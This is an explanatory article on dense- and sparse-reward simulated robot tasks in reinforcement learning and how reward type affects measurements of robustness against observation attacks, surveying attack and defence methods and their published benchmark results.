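# Dense-reward and sparse-reward robot tasks as tests of robustness in reinforcement learning

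## Reward signals, simulated robots and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the environment returns a number, called the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers use the method to train simulated robots to run, navigate mazes and move objects with a mechanical arm. They also try to make the trained agents fail, for instance by feeding them slightly false sensor readings or putting an opponent in their way, and measure robustness by how badly the agents fail. What this measures depends a good deal on whether the task gives a little reward at every step or all of it when the robot reaches a goal.

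### States, actions and returns

A simulation advances in short time steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the robot's joint angles and velocities, and the agent picks an action, such as the forces to apply at the joints. The simulator computes the next state using a transition rule that represents the physics, and a reward function turns the state and action into a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that maps the state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one run of the task, which ends with a fall, a success or a time limit.

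The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write it in the usual discounted form, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 400 adds only about 0.018 to the return.

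Most learning algorithms also estimate a value function, which is the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards. The Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and acting well afterwards. These estimates let a learner credit an early action for a reward that comes much later. They can also help an attacker, because a low value marks a state from which the agent can already expect little return.

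### Dense and sparse reward

A dense reward arrives at nearly every time step. For a running robot, it is mostly forward speed, adjusted for effort and for staying upright. A sparse reward arrives only when the robot achieves a goal, such as crossing a line.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. A walking robot has 1,000 steps to reach a line 20 metres away. The dense reward pays 1 point for every step the robot stays upright and 10 points for every metre it advances. The sparse reward pays 1 point for crossing the line and nothing else. In run A the robot walks slowly and steadily, and is still upright at 18 metres when time runs out. In run B it moves faster, crosses the line at step 400 and falls at step 410, half a metre past it.

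| | Steps upright | Distance | Dense return | Dense return, γ = 0.99 | Sparse return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1,000 | 18 m | 1,180 | 118 | 0 |
| Run B | 410 | 20.5 m | 615 | 148 | 1 |

Run A has a much higher undiscounted dense score than run B, but run B has the higher sparse score. The table includes discounted scores because agents commonly train on discounted returns, while papers often report undiscounted ones, as Duan and colleagues did. Discounting reverses the dense ranking because run A earns its surplus after step 410, when each point counts for less than 2% of its face value. So an agent could learn the hurried gait from a dense reward even though the steady one gets the higher published score. Duan and colleagues found something similar in their experiments, where walkers trained with REINFORCE, an old and simple learning algorithm, tended to jump forward and fall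 over, collecting return quickly but never learning a stable gait.

Robustness, in this literature, means how much of its clean performance (the score with no attack) an agent keeps under interference of a stated kind and strength. Which interference lowers the score depends on the type of reward. Suppose a robot normally covers 21 metres in its 1,000 steps without falling, for a dense return of 1,210 and a sparse return of 1. An attack that slows it to 19 metres, short of the finish line, removes less than 2% of the dense return but all of the sparse return. An attack that knocks the robot over just after the line, at about step 950, removes nearly 60 points from the dense return, almost three times as many as the slowdown, but leaves the sparse return unchanged. Many sparse tasks end the episode at the goal anyway, so the fall would not be recorded.

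A reward can also be sparse even if it arrives at every step. Some robot-arm tasks give a reward of −1 at each step until the arm succeeds and 0 once it has. The learner can't tell from a constant −1 whether the arm is getting closer, and adding 1 to every reward produces the usual sparse pattern of 0 before success and 1 after.

### The robots and their tasks

Most of the tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo and share a common interface provided by the software library OpenAI Gym. *DeepMind Control Suite* (January 2018), which introduced a similar collection, described Gym's continuous-control tasks as the de facto benchmark.

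The best-known family consists of running robots. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes three of them. Hopper is a single leg with a torso, a foot and three powered joints, and it moves only in a vertical plane. Walker2d and HalfCheetah also move only in a vertical plane, and each has two legs and six powered joints, but HalfCheetah has a longer chain of parts. Ant is a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions, and Humanoid is a rough model of a person.

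In the ant mazes, the same four-legged robot has to walk through corridors to a goal, so it must control its legs and choose a route. The Fetch tasks use a simulated seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper, which has to reach a point, push a box, slide a puck or pick something up. In the two-humanoid games, the simulated humanoids compete against each other. In YouShallNotPass, a runner must get past a blocker to a finish line within 500 steps, and in KickAndDefend, a kicker takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper.

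### Where the sparse versions came from

The sparse-reward tasks for single robots began as tests of combining low-level motor control with high-level decisions, rather than of robustness. Duan and colleagues included a maze for this purpose in their 2016 benchmark of 31 tasks. The robot receives a reward only on reaching the goal region, so an agent that never gets there has no return to improve. On the ordinary running task, an ant trained with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, averaged a return of 730.2 over training, against 13.4 for random actions. In the maze, the ant scored 0.0 with TRPO and five other algorithms, the same as with random actions, despite an extensive search over settings and 500 rounds of training. A maze is also harder than a straight track for other reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

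To test exploration when rewards are sparse, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, altered the HalfCheetah task from the same code base. The new version gave a reward of +1 only once the body had moved more than five units forward, within episodes of 500 steps. They considered this a fair test of systematic exploration because an agent "lacks a feedback signal on how to improve its policy" before its first reward. Agents that explored in the common way, by adding random noise to their controls, almost never reached the goal. VIME adds an exploration bonus, an extra reward for encountering the unfamiliar. The agent keeps a probabilistic model of the physics, and its reward at each step is the ordinary reward plus η times the amount by which the latest observation changed that model, where η sets the strength of the bonus. Agents trained this way reached the goal in most cases.

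The Fetch tasks come from separate work on goal-conditioned agents, which receive the goal as an input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced an algorithm that learns from failed attempts by replaying them as though the place reached had been the goal. No standard environments with changeable goals existed, so the researchers built their own around an existing commercial arm. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues then released four Fetch tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The reward is 0 when the object (or the gripper, in the reaching task) is within 5 centimetres of its target and −1 otherwise.

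Plappert and colleagues also trained agents on both kinds of reward. DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns a Q-function and a policy together, typically learned more easily from dense rewards, but with hindsight replay added it did better on sparse ones. The researchers give two likely reasons for this. With sparse rewards, the Q-function only has to distinguish success from failure, whereas a dense reward based on distances and rotations is hard to fit. A dense reward also pushes the policy towards one strategy, such as rotating an object directly towards its target when it would be better to grasp it properly first. They also warn against drawing conclusions from FetchReach alone, the easiest of the four tasks, because partly broken implementations sometimes learn it.

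The ant mazes in current use come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of logged data for offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot try anything out. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the maze comes in three layouts. Because the agent does not explore, the sparse reward instead tests whether it can work out which logged actions contributed to a distant reward. The task also tests stitching, which means assembling a path from A to C out of one recorded path from A to B and another from B to C. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that an episode ends at the goal, so the maximum return is 1. Researchers still rely on these data. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (November 2026) lists six of the ant-maze datasets, each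 with a million transitions.

The borrowing of tasks for robustness research is easiest to follow in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*. In that paper, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) attacked trained agents in thirteen single-robot tasks, four with dense rewards and nine with sparse ones. The sparse tasks are six running or standing-up tasks, two ant mazes and FetchReach, which uses a robot arm. They cite D4RL and a later paper on goal-reaching for the mazes, and Plappert and colleagues for the arm. The running tasks are less closely tied to the two papers cited for them. One of those papers is *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, in which Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) wanted to show that a policy trained to visit many different states is a good starting point for later tasks. In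 their sparse robot tasks, an ant rights itself, jumps more than three units high or travels more than seven units from its start, and a humanoid stands up. None has a hopper or a two-legged walker crossing a line. The earlier task most similar to the sparse HalfCheetah is the HalfCheetah task in VIME.

Zheng and colleagues say they chose the tasks because earlier papers had used them and because the set was diverse. Both reasons are sensible, but neither concerns how a sparse reward affects a measurement of robustness, and the problem changed when the tasks moved from exploration research to robustness research. In the exploration papers, an untrained agent has to find its first reward by chance. In the robustness experiments, the agent under attack, called the victim, has finished training and averages between 0.91 and 0.99 on the nine sparse tasks when it is not attacked, so the attacker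 has to find a rare event, the victim's failure.

### How an attacker can interfere

The first attacks on trained agents altered their observations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the images from four Atari video games just before they reached the policy network. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the network's loss J changes with each input x and then shifts every input by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss: η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any one input. On a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more, although the altered images were identical to the originals once rounded to ordinary 8-bit form. The same principle applies to a running robot, whose inputs are joint angles and velocities. The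 attack leaves the robot's true state unchanged, but the policy picks an action suited to a slightly different state.

An attacker may also leave the observations alone and alter the policy's actions before they reach the motors. In a two-player game, the attacker usually controls only the opposing humanoid. The victim observes that humanoid's posture and position, so its movements can lead the victim into bad decisions without any tampering with the victim's observations or actions.

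A more ordinary threat is a change in physics after training. A policy that learned to walk on carpet may have to walk on ice, or carry more mass than it did in training. Pinto and colleagues argued that extra forces on the robot can represent all such mismatches. They alternated between training an adversary to apply those forces, to Hopper's foot or to both feet of Walker2d, and training the robot to withstand them. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's.

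All of these attacks target an agent while it acts, either during or after training. Data corruption happens earlier, when someone changes the logged states, actions, rewards or transitions in an offline dataset, such as D4RL, before the agent learns from it. In a sparse-reward log, nearly every reward is zero, so only the few transitions that end at the goal indicate what the task is.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the policy network's architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks these, but can query the victim, train an imitation of it, attack the imitation and apply the resulting perturbations to the original. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024)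 describes another black-box method, Robust Sarsa, which estimates the victim's Q-function from recordings of its behaviour.

Access to a victim's internals can greatly reduce the training an attacker needs. In the two-player experiments of *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), the best attackers with this access did as well after 5 million training steps as a black-box attacker did after 50 million.

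"Black-box" covers a range of assumptions about what an attacker can access, and the differences matter for sparse rewards. Huang and colleagues let their black-box attacker use the training environment and, in one variant, the training algorithm. Zheng and colleagues withhold the victim's value function and training reward, arguing that a deployed robot carries neither. Their attacker sees the state of the environment but has to rely on a surrogate reward that only indicates whether the victim succeeded. An attacker can therefore receive a sparse reward even when the victim learned from a dense one.

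### Who runs short of information

A sparse reward can limit the information available to the victim during training, to the attacker during its search, and to the researcher reading the final score. These problems are separate, and fixing one may not help with the others.

When rewards are sparse, the victim (the agent under attack) may never learn the task. An attack then has no learned performance to reduce, and a robustness score is meaningless. Exploration bonuses and hindsight replay both help the victim learn, so how much sparse rewards hinder it depends as much on the learning algorithm as on the task.

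If the victim succeeds in every episode, each attempted attack earns the same score, and the attacker cannot tell which attempt came closest. This can make a vulnerable victim look robust. On the sparse Walker2d task, the victim averaged 0.95 with no attack, 0.94 under random noise and 0.85 under SA-RL, an attack in which a second policy learns what perturbations to add. A different attack, with the same budget but an exploration bonus, reduced the same victim's average to −0.04. The 0.85 mostly reflected the limits of SA-RL's search, and running more test episodes would have made that figure more precise without revealing the weakness.

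Sparse rewards give the researcher little information, only a success or failure for each episode. At a true success rate of 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points over 100 episodes and 1.6 points over 1,000, the number Zheng and colleagues ran for each sparse task. Even a precise success rate does not distinguish a robot that stopped a step short of the line from one that fell at the start. A dense return includes more detail but adds it all into one sum. Under the invented scoring above, a robot that stands still for 615 steps and then falls over earns 615 points, the same as the robot in run B that crossed the line.

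## Running tasks with a reward at every step

Most robustness scores for simulated robots come from four running tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. All four mainly reward forward speed, but they differ in their smaller reward terms and in what happens after a fall. These differences determine how far an attacker can lower the score. On Ant, for example, falling does not produce the lowest scores.

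### What each robot earns

The reward for each step is the sum of a few terms. The forward term is the robot's average speed over the step, in metres per second. The alive bonus is a fixed amount added for every step in which the robot has not fallen. The control cost subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared actions (Σa²), which penalises violent movement.

| Robot | Forward speed | Alive bonus | Control cost | Episode ends early when |
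|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | × 1 | 1 | 0.001 × Σa² | the torso drops to 0.7 m or leans more than 0.2 radians (11°) |
| Walker2d | × 1 | 1 | 0.001 × Σa² | the torso leaves the range 0.8–2.0 m or leans more than 1 radian (57°) |
| HalfCheetah | × 1 | none | 0.1 × Σa² | never |
| Ant | × 1 | 1 | 0.5 × Σa² | the torso leaves the range 0.2–1.0 m |

An episode that does not end early lasts 1,000 steps. The HalfCheetah row follows *Half Cheetah*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym. The same documentation covers Hopper and Ant. Ant's height limits are the defaults in a reimplementation, MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*. Ant also has a small penalty for hard impacts, although the Farama Foundation warns that some older software combinations always computed the contact forces as zero.

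A Hopper agent that earns 3,200 points in a full episode gets 1,000 for staying up and about 2,200 for speed, while the control cost subtracts at most 3. If an attack tips the torso past 11 degrees at step 200, the episode ends and the robot keeps roughly 640 points. The attacker only has to do this once, and the earlier it happens, the more reward the robot loses.

A HalfCheetah episode runs to step 1,000 even if the robot lands on its back, so the attacker has to prevent progress for the whole episode or make the robot run backwards. With six joints and actions capped at 1, a robot that makes no progress scores between 0 and −600, depending on how hard it works its motors.

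On Ant, the control cost for eight joints can reach 4 points a step, against an alive bonus of 1. An ant that thrashes in place can therefore lose 3 points a step, or 3,000 in an episode, while one that falls over immediately finishes near zero. An attacker that minimises the return does better by keeping the ant on its feet, so a very low score is evidence of thrashing or backward running rather than a quick fall.

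### The state-adversarial decision process

Nearly all the work on these tasks uses a definition from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the ordinary model of reinforcement learning, with a set B(s) for every state s, which contains the false observations the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. At each step the adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent chooses its action as though ν(s) were true. The simulator then computes the reward and the next state from the true state s. They call this extended model a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

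B(s) is normally a box around the true state. Each number in the observation is first scaled by its usual spread, so that joint angles and velocities are comparable, and may then change by at most the perturbation budget ε. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) lists the budgets that most papers use: 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 0.15 for Ant. These budgets are conventions, and a score on Walker2d reflects an attacker with a third of the budget allowed on HalfCheetah.

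For a fixed victim, the strongest possible adversary is well defined. The victim's value under that adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]. Here the action a is drawn from π(· | ŝ), R is the reward, and s′ is the next state.

This equation has the same form as the one for an optimal policy, except that it takes a minimum over observations instead of a maximum over actions. Finding the worst adversary is therefore also a reinforcement-learning problem.

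Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the policy that is best without an adversary earns no reward once an adversary can swap its observations. A policy that acts at random still earns reward because it ignores its observations. They prove that the best defence may have to be random, and that there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the counterpart for attacks on actions. The four attacks below all alter observations.

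### How much a false observation can cost

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. It depends on the total-variation distance between two action distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Their constant was wrong, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected it:

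J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [2 max|R| / (1 − γ)²] × E[ D_TV(π, π_wc) ]

Here J is the expected discounted return, π is the policy without an attack, and π_wc is the same policy acting on the worst observations the adversary can choose. The expectation is over the states that the unattacked policy visits. In the 2020 version, the factor was 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R| and the distance was a maximum over all states.

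The correction hardly changes the bound, raising its factor from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward at γ = 0.99. Both factors are so large that the bound is only informative when the average distance is below 1 − γ, or 1% in this case. Above that, it is no tighter than 2 max|R| / (1 − γ), the most that two discounted returns can ever differ, whatever the attacker does. The bound's practical use is to show that training should limit how far the action distribution moves when the observation changes slightly.

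### How the attacks work

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches B(s) for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most. The policies in these tasks usually output an average action μ(s) and add random noise with covariance Σ, so MAD maximises (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)), the squared shift in the average action relative to the usual noise. This quantity and its gradient are both zero at the true state, so ordinary gradient ascent starting there would not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the search steps. MAD does not use reward, so the large change in action it finds may be harmless.

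Robust Sarsa uses the victim's rewards to learn a Q-function. The attacker runs the fixed victim, records its states, actions and rewards, and fits Q so that Q(s, a) matches r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. An extra penalty discourages Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because otherwise its gradient could reflect quirks of the fitted network. During the attack, the attacker takes several gradient steps on the false observation ŝ to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), holding s at the true state. An older attack evaluated Q at the false state by mistake, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. Robust Sarsa doesn't need the value function from the victim's training, but it still differentiates through the victim's policy network, so Zhang and colleagues count it as a white-box attack. The 2024 survey described in the previous section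 lists it as black-box.

SA-RL, from a 2021 follow-up by some of the same researchers, applies the result about the worst adversary directly by training a second policy, the attacker, with reinforcement learning. The attacker receives the true state, outputs the perturbation, and gets the negative of the victim's reward. Because the victim is frozen, it is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker can learn to plan, for example by making a small change that doesn't lower the victim's reward immediately but leaves the robot off balance a few steps later.

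SA-RL is difficult because the attacker must choose a perturbation for every number in the observation at every step. In the version of Ant that Nakanishi and colleagues used, the observation has 111 numbers. In PA-AD, from 2022, a learned policy chooses only the direction in which to push the victim's action, which has eight numbers on Ant. A numerical search then finds a permitted observation that pushes the action in that direction.

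Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD all benefit from the dense reward, because the attacker can use it to see after every step whether the victim has done slightly worse. SA-RL did little damage on the sparse Walker2d task in the previous section. On HalfCheetah, with a dense reward, Nakanishi and colleagues report that SA-RL cut an undefended agent's score from 5,917 to −128. The comparison isn't controlled, since the victims and robots differ, but the HalfCheetah result shows how much damage SA-RL can do when it gets a reward at every step.

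### How the defences work

The simplest approach is to attack the agent while it learns and let it adapt. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small, and got poor results (see the scores below).

SA-PPO instead adds a penalty to the training objective. For each state the agent visits, the penalty is the largest change in its action distribution that any observation in B(s) could cause, the same maximum that MAD searches for. Computing this maximum exactly takes too much computation. One version of SA-PPO estimates it with the same noisy search as MAD. The other penalizes a guaranteed upper limit on it, computed by convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear units with simple upper and lower bounds.

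However, a smooth policy is not always safe. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the traveller should take the wide one in fog. No amount of smoothing will lead to that choice, because the agent has to consider how false observations could reduce its later rewards.

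ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains an SA-RL attacker against a fixed agent, then trains the agent against the fixed attacker, and repeats. Pinto and colleagues used the same alternating procedure with an adversary that applies forces to the robot, whereas ATLA's adversary changes the agent's observations. ATLA needs about twice as many simulator steps as ordinary training.

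RADIAL and WocaR avoid training an attacker. RADIAL computes PPO's usual objective pessimistically. For an action that turned out better than average, it uses the lowest probability the network could assign under any permitted observation, and for a worse-than-average action it uses the highest. WocaR learns an additional Q-function that estimates the return under the worst perturbations, and steers the policy towards actions where that estimate is high.

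### The 2020 results

Zhang and colleagues tested one PPO agent per method over 50 episodes. On Hopper, the ordinary agent averaged 3,168 without an attack and 2,915 under random noise of the permitted size. The MAD attack reduced the average to 1,505, and an attack combining Robust Sarsa and MAD reduced it to 733. At its normal reward per step, the robot would collect 733 points in about 230 steps, so the score is consistent with an early fall but doesn't prove one.

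On Walker2d, the MAD attack lowered the ordinary agent's average reward only from 4,620 to 4,469, but Robust Sarsa lowered it to 914. Testing with MAD alone would have made the agent seem robust.

Agents trained under attack performed poorly even when tested without one. In these tests, the Hopper agent averaged 174 points if the researchers had attacked half of its training steps and 6 if they had attacked every step. On Walker2d, the corresponding scores were −11 and −113. Attacking these agents after training barely lowered their scores because the scores were already so low, which is a good reason to always report the clean score alongside the attacked one.

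SA-PPO did much better. On Hopper, one version's score fell from 3,523 without an attack to 1,403 under the strongest attack, and the other's fell from 3,704 to 1,224. On Humanoid, the noisy-search version averaged 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under attack, while ordinary PPO averaged 5,271 and 884. PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so the researchers trained each kind of agent at least 15 times. They found that most SA-PPO agents were consistently better under attack. They did not test the agents against SA-RL or PA-AD, which came later.

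### Stronger attacks and cheaper training

Nakanishi and colleagues (June 2025) included both. Their own defence, VALT (virtual alternative training), relies on the attacker's reward being the negative of the agent's. The value function the attacker would have to learn is therefore the agent's own with the sign reversed, and the agent is already learning that function. VALT uses it to compute the perturbations and needs no extra simulator steps. VALT-SOFT trains a small model to favour low-value observations, while VALT-EPS mixes uniform noise with the worst observation a gradient search can find.

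VALT builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. For the median training run, the table gives the score without attacks, then the lowest average score under any of eight attacks, over 20 episodes. Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC use the SA-PPO penalty.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
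| PPO | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
| Robust-PPO | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| Robust-SAC | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
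| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

The Robust-PPO agent on Walker2d is the clearest example in these results of an agent that withstands one attack but fails under a stronger one. It scored 4,097 under Robust Sarsa, close to its 4,323 without an attack, and would have passed the 2020 tests easily. Learned attackers reduced its score to 281, below the undefended PPO agent's score.

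VALT scores best under attack on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Walker2d, Robust-SAC does slightly better than VALT-SOFT. On Ant, Robust-PPO does better than both versions of VALT, though it needed 10 million simulator steps compared with VALT's 3 million. Needing fewer training steps is therefore as much a reason to use VALT as its robustness. On Hopper, it trained for half a million steps, while ATLA trained for 10 million.

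Under the worst attack, plain SAC lost only 7% of its Hopper score, while plain PPO lost 71%. Nakanishi and colleagues point to earlier theory that SAC's bonus for varied actions brings some robustness, although that theory concerns changes in physics and rewards. Plain SAC was not robust on HalfCheetah, where its score fell from nearly 11,000 to below zero. The defended SAC agents there gave up over 40% of the clean score. On Ant, plain SAC scored −1,953, which is possible under the reward terms only if the robot stays up for a long time and keeps losing points.

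### Removing connections

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses a quite different defence, setting some of the network's connection weights to zero during training. Its argument starts from the 2020 bound. When a network's input moves by ε, its output moves by at most ε times a product of norms of its weight matrices. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase those norms, so it cannot worsen the guaranteed limit on the damage.

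The title claims more than the theorem does. Pruning can't worsen the guarantee, but the guarantee is very loose, and an agent's actual score under attack can fall while the guarantee improves. Pedley and colleagues report an example themselves: on Walker2d, robustness rose at first and then collapsed once they had removed more than half of the weights. (They also use the old constant in the bound, which makes little difference, since the argument works with any fixed constant.)

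The experiments compared pruned agents with an unpruned SA-PPO agent over five training runs. The best pruning level was the one with the highest average of clean and attacked scores. When the smallest weights were removed, the best level on Hopper was 30%, which left the clean score unchanged and multiplied the score under the worst attack by 1.63. On HalfCheetah the best level was 90%, which multiplied the clean score by 1.02 and the score under the worst attack by 1.24. On Walker2d it was 70%, and the corresponding factors were 1.33 and 1.09. The levels for HalfCheetah and Walker2d are above the ranges given in the paper's text, which are 50–70% and 30–50% respectively.

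The gains from pruning may be overstated because the best pruning level was chosen using the same scores that measure the gains. The least successful Walker2d run averaged only 0.53 of the unpruned baseline under attack. The attacks were random noise, a value-guided attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, but not a learned attacker. Since Robust-PPO collapsed on Walker2d, pruning also needs to be tested against a learned attacker.

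### A much larger search for weaknesses

Andam and colleagues ran such a test in September 2026 for the older penalties, but not for pruning. They trained 2,328 attackers with different settings for each method on each task: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa. They ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes. Earlier papers had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The attacks alone took about 33,000 processor-hours.

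SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR each add a penalty with a fixed weight, which the researcher has to tune. A newer family of defences, RaC ("robustness as a constraint"), adjusts the weight during training. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial raise it when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a set share of the current return, such as 20%, and lower it otherwise. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return not drop from one update to the next.

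In the full results below, "SA" is the SA-PPO penalty. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of episodes.

| Task and method | Clean | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah** (ε = 0.15) | | | | |
| WocaR | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 4,469 | 4,458 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 4,698 | 4,872 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
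| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 4,620 | 4,780 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| **Hopper** (ε = 0.075) | | | | |
| WocaR | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| WocaR + SA | 3,147 | 1,151 | 1,280 | 1,218 |
| RaC-Mono | 2,782 | 1,157 | 1,217 | 1,367 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| RADIAL + SA | 2,877 | 1,057 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
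| RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
| SA | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| RaC-SA | 2,276 | 1,227 | 1,074 | 1,112 |
| **Walker2d** (ε = 0.05) | | | | |
| WocaR | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| RADIAL | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| RADIAL + SA | 4,588 | 4,134 | 4,118 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |
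| SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 |

On Walker2d, WocaR alone scored 185 under its worst attack and the SA penalty alone scored 401, but an agent with both scored 4,444. Andam and colleagues explain this by deriving new bounds on the performance gap, in which the WocaR and RADIAL terms each appear alongside the SA penalty. The bounds are a reasonable motivation for combining either term with the SA penalty, but they are too loose to predict a tenfold improvement. The result also explains why WocaR scored much higher on the same task in the previous table (3,791), where Nakanishi and colleagues ran it with a smoothness penalty.

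A method from the new RaC family has the highest score in every attack column. The margins are smaller on Walker2d, where RaC-Radial's lowest score is 4,644, only 200 points above that of WocaR + SA. RaC-Radial's returns there also vary more, with a standard deviation of 1,300 to 2,000 points, depending on the attack, compared with about 150 to 840 for WocaR + SA. Someone who cared about avoiding bad episodes might well choose WocaR + SA. RaC is also sensitive to the permitted loss. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 under Robust Sarsa with a permitted loss of 20% and 888 with a permitted loss of 10%.

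Hopper remains the hardest of the three tasks to defend. Under the worst attack, the best agent on HalfCheetah kept 96% of its clean score and the best on Walker2d kept 83%, but the best on Hopper kept 57%. The rule that ends a Hopper episode at an 11-degree lean probably contributes, because a defence has to prevent every serious stumble. The rule can't fully explain the gap, because Nakanishi and colleagues' SAC agents faced it too and lost very little of their score, though against far fewer attackers.

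### What carries over to real robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. One had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in tunnels and caves. The learned attacker could falsify the robot's perceived orientation by up to 3 degrees, alter the user's speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and, in simulation only, push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

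The attack on orientation and commands made the robot fall on flat ground in simulation. It destabilised the real robot in the same way, although the researchers stopped those trials just before a fall to protect the hardware. With the orientation error limited to 2 degrees, the attack failed in both settings. The 3-degree limit is realistic, because the robot's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much during an ordinary indoor walk. None of the three kinds of interference was enough by itself, but any two together were.

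Shi and colleagues first gave their attacker the negative of the controller's training reward, as SA-RL does, but it never learned to make the robot fall. The attacker gained more from making the robot walk badly, because a fall would have ended the penalties. The same problem occurred on Ant, but this robot's falls are expensive. The attacker that worked lost a point for every step the robot survived and received extra reward for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. Without the survival term, it again failed to cause falls. Without the terms for tilting and shaking, it still succeeded but took 650 training rounds to converge instead of 240.

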